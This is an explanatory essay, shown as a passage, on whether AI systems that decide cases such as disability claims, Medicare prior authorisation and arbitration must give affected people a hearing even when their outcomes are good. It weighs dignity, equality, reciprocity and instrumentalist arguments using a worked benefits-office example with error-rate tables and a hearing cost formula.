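# Does legitimate AI decision-making require that people have a say, even when the outcomes are good?

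## What it means to have a say when an AI decides

Procedural justice is fairness in how an authority reaches a decision, rather than in what it decides. Psychologists and lawyers have studied it systematically since the early 1970s, at first in simulated court cases and later in workplaces. Their best-known finding, the voice effect, is that people judge a procedure fairer when it gives them a chance to speak, often even when speaking cannot change the result. Legal and political philosophers have argued, on separate grounds, that whoever holds power over people owes them a hearing. In most of this work, scholars assumed that a human would make the decision.

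AI systems now make some decisions that officials used to make. Suppose such a system decides well, and better than the officials did. Does it still have to give people a say, or are good decisions enough to make its authority over them legitimate? The answer depends a good deal on what "a say", "good" and "legitimate" mean, and all three terms are ambiguous.

Some AI systems already come close to deciding important matters. In six US states, companies under contract to Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, use AI to issue initial decisions on requests for certain procedures, and a licensed clinician must sign off before a formal denial, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. AAA-ICDR (2025), the American Arbitration Association and its international division, announced an AI arbitrator that drafts rulings in construction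 disputes for a human arbitrator to approve or rewrite. The National Law Review reports that it currently handles claims up to $25,000. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI with a more limited role, which analyses food-assistance cases and flags possible problems, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

Medicare and the arbitrators still have a person sign the final decision, at least on paper. In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI decides 100,000 disability claims a year without a human signature. It reads the application and the medical records, applies the eligibility rules, grants 70,000 claims and refuses 30,000. It wrongly refuses 1,500 claims and wrongly grants 500, for a total of 2,000 errors, or 2%. The officials it replaced had an error rate of 8%, or 8,000 errors a year on the same caseload. A real office could only estimate its errors.

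### Who speaks and who listens

People who call for a "human voice" in automated decisions may want the affected person to be able to speak, or they may want a human to listen. A system can meet either demand without meeting the other.

The phrase "having your day in court" is ambiguous in the same way. It might mean a hearing before another human being, or only that whoever or whatever decides your case hears you out first. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) discuss the common objection, based on the first reading, that a machine could never provide a day in court. Their experiments with American participants give some support to each reading. Participants rated proceedings before human judges as fairer than those before AI judges, a difference they call the human-AI fairness gap, but a hearing raised the ratings of the AI proceedings too.

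In the benefits office, the AI could invite every claimant to write a statement and take it into account, without any human reading it. Or the office could hire an official to review each refusal without contacting the claimant. Medicare's sign-off rule is closer to the second arrangement, because it requires a clinician to approve the AI's denials but does not by itself give the patient a chance to say anything.

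Even the human part of the process can involve little scrutiny. One official signing all 30,000 refusals over 250 eight-hour working days would have four minutes for each. If the official signs without reading, the office is human-washing, which means using nominal human oversight to make an automated procedure look legitimate.

### Speaking and deciding

The distinction between having a voice and having power over the decision comes from the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, who ran experiments on courtroom procedure in the 1970s. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes the scheme they published in 1978. Decision control is the degree to which the parties to a dispute can dictate its outcome on their own. Process control is "control over the development and selection of information" on which the decision will be based.

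Thibaut and Walker used the two terms to compare legal systems. In an inquisitorial court, the model they associated with continental Europe, the judge has both kinds of control. The judge gathers the evidence, hears from the parties when it seems useful, and rules. In an adversarial court, as in the United States or England, the judge or jury still makes the decision, but the parties control what the court hears, because they investigate the facts and choose what to present.

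That mattered to people. *Procedural Justice*, by Bobocel and Gosse, reports that participants in simulated disputes preferred the adversarial procedure because they thought it fairer, although they had no control over the verdict in either procedure. *Procedure*, a 1976 article by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues from Thibaut and Walker's team, describes an earlier experiment in which participants compared five procedures. They ranked the adversarial procedure first and bargaining, which gives the two sides complete control over both evidence and result, last. People apparently wanted to control how their own side was presented but have an outsider settle the dispute.

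In the same experiment, participants whom the evidence favoured were more positive about inquisitorial procedures than those whom it went against, who were more positive about adversarial procedures and bargaining. So people seem to want control over the evidence at least partly because they hope for a better result.

In 1977 the psychologist Robert Folger gave process control the name "voice". In most of this debate, voice now means the chance to put one's views, facts or arguments to whoever decides. This is slightly narrower than Thibaut and Walker's process control, which also covers the investigation. A disability claimant who sends the office a letter has voice, while one who can order a fresh medical examination and choose which reports go into the file has something nearer to full process control. Decision control would be a veto over the refusal, or a binding vote on the eligibility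 rules. Hardly anyone wants claimants to award themselves benefits, so the current dispute is mostly about voice.

Voice can be worth having for two kinds of reason. It has instrumental value when it improves the decision or the speaker's chance of getting what they want. Thibaut and Walker explained their results this way, arguing that people want control over the evidence because it gives them indirect control over the outcome. Voice has non-instrumental value if it is worth having apart from any effect on the outcome, for instance as a sign of respect. If its value is purely instrumental, a hearing becomes less useful as the AI becomes more accurate, and would have almost no point with a near-perfect AI. Any non-instrumental value would be lost without a hearing, however accurate the AI was.

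Thibaut and Walker thought that different disputes called for different amounts of process control. They recommended leaving everything to one neutral investigator when all parties gain from the right answer, as in a scientific question. When one side's gain is the other's loss, they wanted the parties to control the evidence, and they put all legal cases in this category. A disability claim is hard to classify because whether a person can work looks like a question of fact, best left to the most accurate investigator, yet the claimant has money at stake in the answer. Sevier tested the classification on members of the public and found that they regard some legal disputes, such as who committed a murder, as chiefly about truth. Defenders of an accurate AI can therefore find some support in the same theory that made voice prominent.

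### Before, during and after

People can have a say at three points. Before any claim arrives, the office can hold a consultation, which means asking affected people for their views on the system's rules or aims before fixing them. For example, it might ask disabled people how the AI should treat conditions that flare up and subside. While a claim is open, the office can hold a hearing, in person or in writing. After a refusal, it can allow an appeal. A decision system is contestable if an affected person can challenge a decision and have it reconsidered, so a complaints address that doesn't lead to reconsideration is not enough.

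Actual systems spread these chances unevenly. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) give the parties a good deal of say during the case. Each side files its arguments and evidence, then comments on the AI's summaries of them before the AI drafts a ruling. After the ruling, a party has ten business days to ask for the correction of clerical, typographical or calculation errors, and the human arbitrator cannot revisit anything else. In the Medicare programme, patients and providers can appeal after the decision. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, has left all their existing rights of appeal in place, and it withholds payment from contractors for denials overturned on appeal.

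The timing of an appeal can matter as much as the right to one. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) write in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* that government records show delays and denials of care under the programme, along with reports of harm to patients. A patient who wins an appeal gets the treatment late, and some harm from waiting may be permanent. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about money in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), when it required states to hold a hearing before cutting off a person's welfare benefits.

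The moments also differ in what a person can change. A hearing or an appeal concerns one file, while a consultation concerns the rule that the AI will apply to all 100,000. If the eligibility rules exclude a claimant's condition, the AI will be correct to refuse the claim, and a hearing or an appeal that follows the rules will uphold the refusal. The claimant's objection is to the rule itself, and the time to raise it was during a consultation, before the office adopted the rule.

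### Good outcomes

"The outcomes are good" can mean that a decision gives the person what they wanted, that it is correct in this case, or that the system decides well on average. The first is usually called outcome favourability. The other two are kinds of outcome quality, which means correctness or justice by some stated standard, whoever gains. The three can differ widely, as in the benefits office example.

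| | Entitled to benefit | Not entitled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI grants | 69,500 | 500 | 70,000 |
| AI refuses | 1,500 | 28,500 | 30,000 |
| Total | 71,000 | 29,000 | 100,000 |

Decisions are favourable for 70,000 people and correct for 98,000. They are far better on average than before, with 6,000 fewer errors a year. But 500 people receive a favourable decision that is incorrect, and 28,500 receive an unfavourable one that is correct.

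Even an excellent system refuses many people, and here 28,500 of the 30,000 refusals (95%) are correct. An AI that never made a mistake would still refuse 29,000 claims. If the reason for giving people a say is to catch errors, it applies directly only to the 1,500 people refused by mistake. A case for hearing the other 28,500 has to show that a hearing is worth something even though, under the current rules, it should not change the decision.

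The overall error rate also understates the risk for a person whose claim was refused. The AI gets 2% of all claims wrong, but 5% of refusals. A refused claimant may have no way of telling whether their own refusal was a mistake. The office as a whole used to make errors at a higher rate, but that is little comfort to the claimant.

Psychologists and engineers tend to mean different things by a good or bad outcome. Bobocel and Gosse report that voice makes people more willing to accept undesirable outcomes, meaning outcomes the person did not want, though these may have been correct. A developer who claims good outcomes usually means that decisions are accurate across the caseload. Accuracy is always measured against a standard, so if the eligibility rules are unjust, an AI with a 2% error rate is still applying unjust rules.

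### Legitimacy as belief and as entitlement

An authority has perceived legitimacy when people believe that it is entitled to decide and that they ought to obey it. It has normative legitimacy when it is morally entitled to decide, whatever people believe.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that good performance is not enough to make people believe a decision-maker is legitimate. Abiri's main evidence is social media. The platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but they still faced a crisis of legitimacy because the public wanted to know what right a handful of firms had to set the rules. Abiri thinks that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face the same problem. Chen and colleagues point out that people obey the law partly because they regard it as fair, so this lack of perceived legitimacy has practical consequences.

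People can be wrong in either direction about whether an office is entitled to make decisions. The benefits office might send courteous letters and invite every claimant to write a statement, then delete the statements unread. Claimants who didn't know this might think very well of the office, and they would be mistaken. Or the office might do everything morality requires, and some people might still resent it because they dislike dealing with a machine.

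Experiments on having a say measure what people believe about how they were treated. If they show that claimants feel better treated after a hearing, an office that wants claimants' cooperation has a reason to hold hearings. But it takes a moral argument to show that the office wrongs claimants by refusing to hear them.

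## The case that a say is owed whatever the outcome

Several philosophers and lawyers hold that anyone with authority over people has to hear them, or at least answer to them, even when the decisions are good. They give different reasons for this and don't all call for the same thing.

The hardest question for them is whether someone has a complaint when the benefits office was correct to refuse them. Suppose one of the 28,500 people in that position is a former roofer with a bad back. Under the rules, anyone who can do desk work can work, and the medical records show that the roofer can. The office asked only for an application form, which had boxes for diagnoses and dates but no room for argument. A hearing would have ended in the same refusal.

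### Dignity

In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that other philosophers neglect procedure when they describe the rule of law. They usually say it requires rules that are general, public, clear and laid down in advance. But people in Pakistan called for the rule of law to oppose an attempt to dismiss judges, and lawyers for the detainees at Guantanamo Bay called for it because they wanted hearings where their clients could answer the evidence.

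Waldron adds procedures that a government must follow before it imposes any "penalty, stigma, or serious loss". The person affected must get a hearing before an impartial tribunal, where they can present evidence and argue about what the law means. The tribunal must give reasons that address the evidence and arguments it heard, and the person must have some right of appeal.

Behind the list is a claim about dignity. Someone deciding what to do about "a rabid animal or a dilapidated house" needs only to get the facts right and choose sensibly. People are different because they can explain themselves. The argument, in steps, is roughly this:

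1. A person subject to a rule has their own view of how it applies to them, and can explain it.
2. Respecting that person's dignity involves listening to their view before imposing a serious loss on them.
3. An authority that imposes the loss without a hearing has not listened, however accurate its decision.
4. It has therefore failed to respect their dignity.

None of these steps depends on the hearing changing the result, so the roofer has a complaint even if it would not have. The office assessed the claim without hearing from the roofer, much as a surveyor assesses a house. According to the group-value theory of voice in psychology, people take a hearing as a sign of their standing, but Waldron's argument is a moral one and would apply even to a claimant who didn't care about being heard.

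Step 2 is the most open to dispute. A defender of the office could say that applying fair rules accurately is itself a way of respecting people, and that an office with a 2% error rate shows more regard for claimants than one that gives them a courteous hearing but has an error rate of 8%. Waldron has a partial answer. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz defined courts by the binding rulings they issue on how rules apply to people, so a secret tribunal that never hears the accused would count as a court. Waldron thinks most people would refuse to call such an arrangement a legal system. He may be right about the word "law", but that won't persuade someone who would happily replace law with something more accurate.

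Waldron's point about legal argument is harder for the office to dismiss. The roofer might argue that "able to do desk work" should mean able to do it for a full working week, because the rest of the scheme makes no sense otherwise. Until someone has considered that argument, the office can't be sure that the refusal was correct, since its error rate assumes a settled reading of the rules. Waldron admits that the law becomes less predictable as people get more room to argue about it, and predictability is also a way of respecting people because it lets them plan. His point also depends partly on a say being useful for reaching the right decision, and many of the 28,500 will have no such argument to make.

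In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) gives an older account of what a hearing involves. A baseball umpire and a judge at a livestock fair both have to be impartial, but nobody has an assured right to argue a case before them. Courts differ because the people affected take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. If they can take part only in this way, the decision must be reasoned too, or the proceeding becomes a farce. A vote counts even if the voter had no reason for it, but a litigant has no part in the decision unless someone weighs their arguments. An office therefore denies claimants a part in the decision if it deletes their statements unread, or if its AI reads the statements but they cannot affect the result.

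Fuller was describing what adjudication requires, and did not think officials should use it for every decision. It works badly for what Fuller calls polycentric problems, in which every part of the decision affects every other part. One example is dividing a collection of paintings that a will left to two museums in equal shares. If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and something else more, so neither side has a clear issue to argue. Courts could not set a whole country's wages and prices either, because each possible change would affect a different set of people.

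The roofer's claim looks suitable for a hearing, since granting it would not normally change what anyone else should get. The eligibility rules and the budget behind them are much more like wages and prices. Fuller's argument therefore supports a hearing on the roofer's file more than it supports letting the roofer contest the desk-work rule as if in court.

The dignity argument concerns "human voice" in the sense of the affected person speaking. Waldron and Fuller both had human courts in mind, and Waldron's list includes a legally trained judicial officer. But they require the listener to attend to the arguments and respond to them. To conclude that the listener must be human, one would have to add that no machine can do this.

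### Equality

A servant is still inferior to their master even if the master looks after the servant's interests as carefully as their own. The philosopher Niko Kolodny (2023) argues that a concern to avoid this sort of inferiority lies behind much of political thought, including the case for democracy and the rule of law, and that appeals to freedom or to a fair distribution of goods cannot explain these ideas by themselves. If Kolodny is right, people who live under common rules have a claim that no one stands above them, and rulers who shut everyone else out of decisions violate that claim even when they decide well.

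In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff reconstructs an argument by Thomas Christiano, another philosopher of democracy, which starts from each person's very strong interest in being publicly recognised as an equal. Just laws may not provide this recognition, even though on Christiano's view they advance everyone's interests equally, because people misjudge interests, including their own, and disagree about how much each one matters. A policy that weighs everyone's interests equally can therefore look like contempt to those who lose by it. An equal vote is a form of respect that everyone can recognise, even when they disagree about the result.

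This is a good reason to doubt that an accurate AI would be enough. The roofer can't tell from a refusal letter whether the rules gave people with bad backs what they were owed.

Viehoff agrees that Christiano has shown why democratic institutions are valuable, but thinks he hasn't shown why the losing side must obey them. Respecting people's capacity for judgement means protecting it and letting them use it, but it doesn't follow that others must treat a vote as a reason to act when they believe the voter is mistaken. An appeal to autonomy doesn't help either, because each voter gives up a large share of control over their own life in return for a tiny share of control over everyone else.

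Viehoff bases his own argument on equal power. Friends, spouses and fellow citizens often disagree but still need a common plan. To remain equals, they can't let whoever is richer or stronger decide. They need a procedure that gives nobody more power than anyone else, and they have to treat its result as binding even when they think it is wrong. The procedure has authority because no one has more of a say than the others, and for this purpose it doesn't matter whether they have any say at all. Viehoff accepts that a coin toss or an impartial arbitrator could therefore also have authority, although democracy may be preferable because it decides better or because taking part is valuable in itself.

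That makes it harder to use Viehoff's argument against the AI. If no company, ministry or faction controlled it, the AI might qualify as an impartial arbitrator, and nobody would have more say than anyone else, since nobody would have any. In practice, the people who choose the training data and decide how to treat borderline cases have more power over the rules than the people who live under them.

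The equality argument is also mostly about the rules. The roofer got no less of a hearing than other claimants. If an elected legislature wrote the desk-work rule, the roofer had the same vote as everyone else on who would write it. That vote is a small share of decision control, which is more than voice. If a contractor privately decided what counts as desk work, the roofer has a complaint, but so does every other citizen, including the people who were granted benefits. A hearing on the roofer's file would not fix that. Consultation would help somewhat, but whoever does the consulting would keep the power. So equality supports the reading on which affected people can speak, or better still vote, but it gives no clear reason to have a human decide each claim.

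### Reciprocity

Most people who want a human involved in AI decisions say that humans catch mistakes machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect this argument to weaken as machines improve, and they look for one that would still hold even if a machine outperformed every human judge.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their argument on what they call role-reversibility. In a democracy, they argue, the people who make decisions should also be subject to decisions of the same kind. A juror could one day be a defendant, and so judges with a sense of "there but for the grace of god". When people who could change places judge each other, the community is ruling itself. An AI cannot stand trial, so even if its verdicts are good, it does not judge as an equal. The two would accept robot judges once robots can also be defendants.

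Reciprocity also gives the roofer a complaint, which is that the AI will never hurt its back or need a disability benefit. Letting the roofer write to the AI would not change that. A human official who refused the claim from the papers, without asking the roofer anything, could meet the standard, because the official could also be injured and need the benefit. Reciprocity is therefore an argument for a human decider, the only one here that clearly is, but it gives the claimant no right to speak. It does rule out human-washing, because an official who signs whatever the AI drafts could need the benefit too but isn't judging anyone.

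Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), connects role-reversibility to mercy. It argues that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that no one could automate mercy even in principle. The argument suits criminal justice, where they developed it, better than a benefits office. Mercy for the roofer would mean paying a benefit that the rules don't allow. Someone with the same back problem but a less sympathetic official would get nothing, and could reasonably call that favouritism.

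Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. For instance, if a judge's vulnerability matters because it prevents carelessness towards people in trouble, careful design and testing might prevent the same carelessness in a machine that isn't vulnerable. Role-reversibility could then be necessary for human judges but not for AI ones.

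The reply succeeds only if reciprocity matters for its effects. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson describe their reason as deontic, meaning that it holds independently of the consequences, so they can answer that being judged by a fellow citizen matters in itself. It is hard to see what would settle this disagreement. Someone who finds it chilling to be judged by something that can never be judged will side with them. But a claimant might doubt that they shared much vulnerability with the healthy, salaried official who used to refuse their claims.

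### Algocracy and the duty to explain

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for government organised around computer algorithms, which then shape and limit how people can take part. Humans may still work in such a system. The argument adapts one by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. If good outcomes are what make authority legitimate, and some people are better at reaching them, it seems that those people should rule. Estlund rejects the conclusion, because a government has to justify its procedures by reasons that the people under them can understand and accept. Danaher thinks that algorithms raise the same problem, perhaps in a worse form:

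1. A legitimate procedure for public decisions must allow people to participate in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far they can do either.
3. Such reliance is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. This is efficient, and the workers know roughly how it operates, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher thinks this rough understanding is not enough when the state is coercing people. To treat citizens as moral equals, the state must let them examine and challenge the factors behind a decision, though they don't need to understand every technical detail.

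The second premise depends a good deal on how the system is designed. Danaher points to trade secrecy, machine-learned rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and layers of software from many teams. These make a system hard to understand, but they don't stop an office from asking claimants for statements. The AI arbitrator for construction disputes already takes comments from the parties.

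Danaher also doesn't claim that participation must take priority over outcomes. Danaher favours a mixed view of legitimacy, in which both outcomes and procedures count. Someone who cared only about outcomes might approve of cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, and a concern for procedure alone might lead someone to approve of a respectful process that ended in disaster. Algorithms may catch more tax evaders and may even be less biased than officials, so Danaher thinks it would be a mistake simply to resist them. On this view, the roofer's inability to examine the decision is a real loss even though the decision was right, but 6,000 fewer errors a year could outweigh that loss.

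The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, separates three questions about power: what it is used for, how it is used, and who has the right to use it. Good outcomes bear only on the first. The second includes whether people can see the evidence and reasons behind a decision against them, defend themselves, and hold the powerful to account. On the third, Lazar holds that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation and that competence is not enough.

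Lazar allows that a good enough end could justify power that fails on the other two counts. Even then, something objectionable remains, and the justification works only if there was no less objectionable way to achieve something comparably good. The benefits office would therefore have to show that it couldn't both hear claimants and keep its error rate at 2%. Apart from cost and delay, it is hard to see why it couldn't do both.

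People can't authorise or control power they can't check, so Lazar adds a publicity requirement. Suppose a town appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. One of them then orders you to pick up some litter. You can't tell whether this person has any authority, and Lazar argues that the town has therefore failed to give them any. Likewise, the public must be able to find out whether the office and its AI are acting within the powers they were given.

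Lazar therefore concludes that the duty to explain is owed mainly to the political community. When a decision is justified in substance, the person it affects will often have no valid complaint, although they may have one if the authority breached their procedural rights. Everyone else does have a complaint against illegitimate power, because they share the right to determine who governs and how. On this view, the roofer's strongest grievance is one they share with a neighbour who has never claimed anything. The office need not explain all 30,000 refusals, as long as it could if asked and a reasonably competent citizen could check the system.

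Waldron would say that the office wronged the roofer in particular. The difference matters in practice because a thorough public audit could meet much of Lazar's demand but could not replace listening to the roofer.

Neither Danaher nor Lazar clearly requires a human to decide each claim. Danaher's "human participation" could mean claimants speaking or officials supervising, and human review is one of several remedies that Danaher considers. Lazar requires that there be people who can explain the system and answer for it, and they could do that without handling individual claims.

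### Tax bills and exam marks

An obvious objection to these arguments, and especially to the dignity argument, is that people accept many decisions without a hearing. A tax authority works out what someone owes and sends a bill, and an examiner marks a paper without speaking to the student. Few taxpayers or students think this treats them like a dilapidated house. If an accurate result is enough for them, the objection goes, it should be enough for the roofer too.

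Different stakes may explain part of the contrast, but not all of it. Waldron's list applies only to penalties, stigma and serious losses, and Lazar says the standards can be very permissive when little is at stake. A disability benefit may be most of a household's income. But a tax bill can ruin a small business, and an exam mark can lose someone a university place.

Discretion explains some of the rest. The tax on a known salary leaves little to argue about, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether someone in constant pain could hold down a desk job. If a hearing exists for reasoned argument, as Fuller thought, it matters less where there is nothing to reason about. Exams are still hard to explain, because marking an essay takes plenty of judgement. Perhaps an examiner is more like Fuller's livestock judge, whose role doesn't include hearing arguments. But the roofer is claiming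 a right, not competing in a contest, and Fuller points out that anyone who claims a right appeals to some principle by which others can test the claim.

The best reply is probably that these people do get a say, either before or after the decision. The taxpayer has usually filed a return, and the candidate's script is itself a submission to the examiner. Taxpayers can generally challenge a bill and take the dispute to a tribunal, and many exam boards will review a mark. If tax bills were final, people would soon stop accepting them, and the objection relies on that acceptance.

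This reply also makes the original claim more modest. It suggests that an authority must hear people before a serious decision becomes final, which may be after it first decides. The office could then send all 30,000 refusals without hearing anyone, as long as the roofer could contest theirs before suffering a loss that winning later would not undo.

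## The case that good outcomes are enough

Instrumentalists think a procedure is worth having only for what it leads to. They want the benefits office to hold a hearing whenever that would do more good than spending the same time and money elsewhere. They think the roofer lost nothing by going unheard, because the office was right to refuse the claim.

### Procedures as tools

The philosopher Richard Arneson applies this view to government as a whole. In *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, Arneson (2004) holds that people have a moral right to political power only to the extent that giving it to them produces the best consequences overall. Most people accept that being born a noble doesn't entitle anyone to power, and Arneson thinks being born an ordinary member of a modern society doesn't entitle anyone to an equal say either. He still supports democracy because he thinks it usually works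 best.

In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), Arneson imagines five strangers in danger on a mountain so steep that they must rope themselves together. Three are experienced climbers. The two novices ask for equal votes on the route, since everyone's safety depends on it. Arneson thinks they have no right to votes that would make the decisions worse and put the others at serious risk. He lowers the stakes to broken bones or a night in the cold, then makes the descent last a lifetime, and still finds no such right. He offers this as an illustration, not a proof, and some readers will feel that the novices do have some claim to an equal vote, even if the danger outweighs it.

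The novices want control over the decision as well as a chance to be heard. Even if the novices get no vote, the guides should listen to them, because one may have a twisted ankle that affects the choice of route. But if the guides already knew about the injury, they would not need to ask about it to choose a good route. An AI with complete medical records might be in the same position.

Arneson also leaves open what counts as a good result, which lets an instrumentalist accommodate some of Kolodny's concerns about equality. A ruler might use power to make everyone else equal, while a democratic majority might use its votes to subordinate a minority, as Arneson suggests Protestants may have done to Catholics in mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland. An instrumentalist could also count a claimant's humiliation as a bad outcome, but this would justify a hearing only if it reduced humiliation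 more cheaply than alternatives such as a better refusal letter.

### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it. The main test is whether they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. For example, people have good reason to avoid poisonous food additives, but few can test for them. If a food safety agency tests well, people do better by treating its rulings as settling the matter.

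An AI could pass this test without giving anyone a say. The test doesn't fit the roofer's case perfectly, because a refusal doesn't require the roofer to do anything. It better fits the officials who pay out the money. They have reason to support people who can't work, and the AI identifies those people more accurately than the office used to.

Raz's second condition is that getting the right answer must matter more than deciding for oneself. Few people, for example, would let even a very wise authority choose their spouse. But the roofer would not have decided the claim anyway, so this condition does little to support giving the roofer a hearing.

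Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz offers reasons of the wrong kind. Suppose you would retire much richer if you obeyed your neighbour's every instruction about money. You might be foolish to ignore your neighbour, but your neighbour would still have no right to give you orders. Likewise, an AI doesn't acquire a right to rule on disability claims just by being good at it. The office can reply that a legislature gave it the job, but then its authority no longer comes from good outcomes alone.

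### As good as the average judge

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) proposes a contest to test whether an AI's decisions are good enough. A program and perhaps ten average human performers carry out the same tasks, and experts assess the results without knowing which are the program's. If the program does at least as well as the average human, Volokh considers it an adequate substitute.

Volokh applies the same standard to bias, asking only that AI judges be "at least as fair as human judges". Testers can give a program the same case twice, changing only a person's race and clearing the program's memory in between, which they can't reliably do with a human judge.

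The experts would choose the opinions that persuaded them most on questions of law. The test for questions of fact would use cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence emerged later. The factual test matters more for disability claims, and the benefits office's AI would easily beat the officials it replaced.

Volokh thinks an AI judge should be evaluated only on its output. He values a human judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to fair and sound results. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), however, argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it could accurately predict a good judge's rulings, because its predictions would come from correlations with things like patterns of syntax in legal texts.

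Volokh's proposal leaves some room for people to have a say, since he is mainly arguing against the need for a human listener. His AI judge would work from documents and statements, and he expects it to give more written reasons than human judges do, because people would have no other grounds for trusting it. He concedes that public refusal to accept AI judges may be reason enough to reject them, though he suspects that cheaper and faster justice would win people over. His thought experiment has since become more realistic. Ehrlich (2026) writes in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* that generative AI can now read both sides' papers and competently draft a ruling.

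### A better machine instead of a human

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain significant decisions that machines make alone. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) looks for a general justification for such a right and doesn't find one.

Huq starts with a case that seems to support letting everyone appeal automated decisions to a human. Catherine Taylor, from Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when a conscientious person looked into it. But Huq points out that human reviewers also turn correct decisions into wrong ones. After the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from a simple sentencing formula in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. In several studies, professionals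 who overrode risk scores made predictions of reoffending less accurate. Solove and Matsumi (2024), who are far more critical of automated decisions than Huq, agree that people often review algorithms' output badly.

Some appeals will come from people unlike Taylor. Huq imagines an "Elizabeth Taylor" whose claim the machine rightly refused, but who wins on appeal. The money she receives could have gone to someone in need.

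Huq therefore proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards. Auditors would look for faults in the system as a whole. If a database confuses people who share a name, correcting it helps all of them, including those who would never have appealed. Huq also doubts that human decisions are more dignified, since a hurried official who dislikes you may be more humiliating than a machine.

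The evidence on overrides seriously challenges the assumption that human review improves accuracy, but its implications for hearings are less clear. A claimant who sends in a missing scan adds a fact, while a judge who departs from a formula may be adding only an opinion. Huq accepts that claimants have useful information, but expects reviewers to struggle to separate it from false claims. The AI might do that better, and it could reconsider a claim when the scan arrives without contradicting Huq's argument.

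Huq also excludes decisions that call for moral judgement, which he thinks machines can't make. Deciding whether the roofer can do desk work may partly call for moral judgement.

### The costs of voice

If the office gave each of the 30,000 refused claimants a one-hour hearing, it would need 15 full-time officials to hold them. At $100 a hearing, they would cost $3 million a year. People with good cases would also wait longer, because they would have to queue with people who had weak ones.

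Hearings also favour people who argue well or can pay someone to argue for them. A retired teacher with a lawyer might win where the roofer would lose, even if their backs were equally bad. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* argues that letting students appeal individual exam grades tends to produce more regressive results than leaving the grades to an algorithm, even one that makes mistakes. Volokh notes that many people already see the courts as slow and biased towards the rich. An AI that reads the same kind of file for everyone could reduce the advantage of people who argue well or can hire a lawyer, as long as the file doesn't depend on how well people fill in the form.

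### When a hearing pays

An instrumentalist can set these costs against the benefits with a simple formula:

**value of a hearing per refusal = chance the refusal is wrong × chance the hearing corrects it × loss from a wrong refusal − cost of the hearing**

Suppose a hearing corrects half of the wrong refusals it considers, a wrong refusal causes a loss of $10,000, and a hearing costs $100.

| Share of refusals that are wrong | Gross benefit per hearing | Net value per hearing | Net value for 30,000 refusals |
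|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $250 | $150 | $4.5 million |
| 2% | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 1% | $50 | −$50 | −$1.5 million |

The benefits office is in the first row, since 1,500 of its 30,000 refusals (5%) are wrong. On these figures, an instrumentalist should want the office to hold hearings now, even though the AI is much more accurate than the officials were. The hearings would correct 750 mistakes a year. They would stop being worthwhile only when fewer than 2% of refusals were wrong.

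These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If hearings also reversed 2% of the correct refusals, and each of those mistakes cost $10,000, the $150 gain in the first row would become a $40 loss. On the other hand, errors may cluster in borderline cases. If only 1% of refusals were wrong, but 200 of the 300 mistakes fell among 3,000 borderline cases, hearings for those cases would be well worth their cost.

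AI could also make hearings much cheaper. Suppose it could reconsider a refused claim in response to a written statement for $1. Even if it caught only one in twenty of its mistakes, this would be worth the money as long as more than one refusal in 500 was wrong. As AI becomes more accurate, the instrumental case for a human listener might therefore disappear long before the case for letting the claimant speak.

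Under the formula, halving the errors halves the gross benefit of a hearing, with everything else fixed. So if people want a say only as protection against mistakes, they should want it less from a system that they believe makes few mistakes. A hiring experiment discussed later tested this prediction.

All this assumes that the office knows its error rate, although an office that never hears from claimants may not discover its mistakes.

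### Who decides what is good

To use the formula, someone has to decide which refusals are wrong. Under the present rules, the roofer's refusal is correct, but many people would say that someone with a back that bad can't really work, even at a desk. If they are right, and 6,000 of the 28,500 "correct" refusals went to people like the roofer, the AI wrongly refuses 7,500 people a year instead of 1,500. People who hold this view might even prefer the old officials, who approved some of those claimants by mistake.

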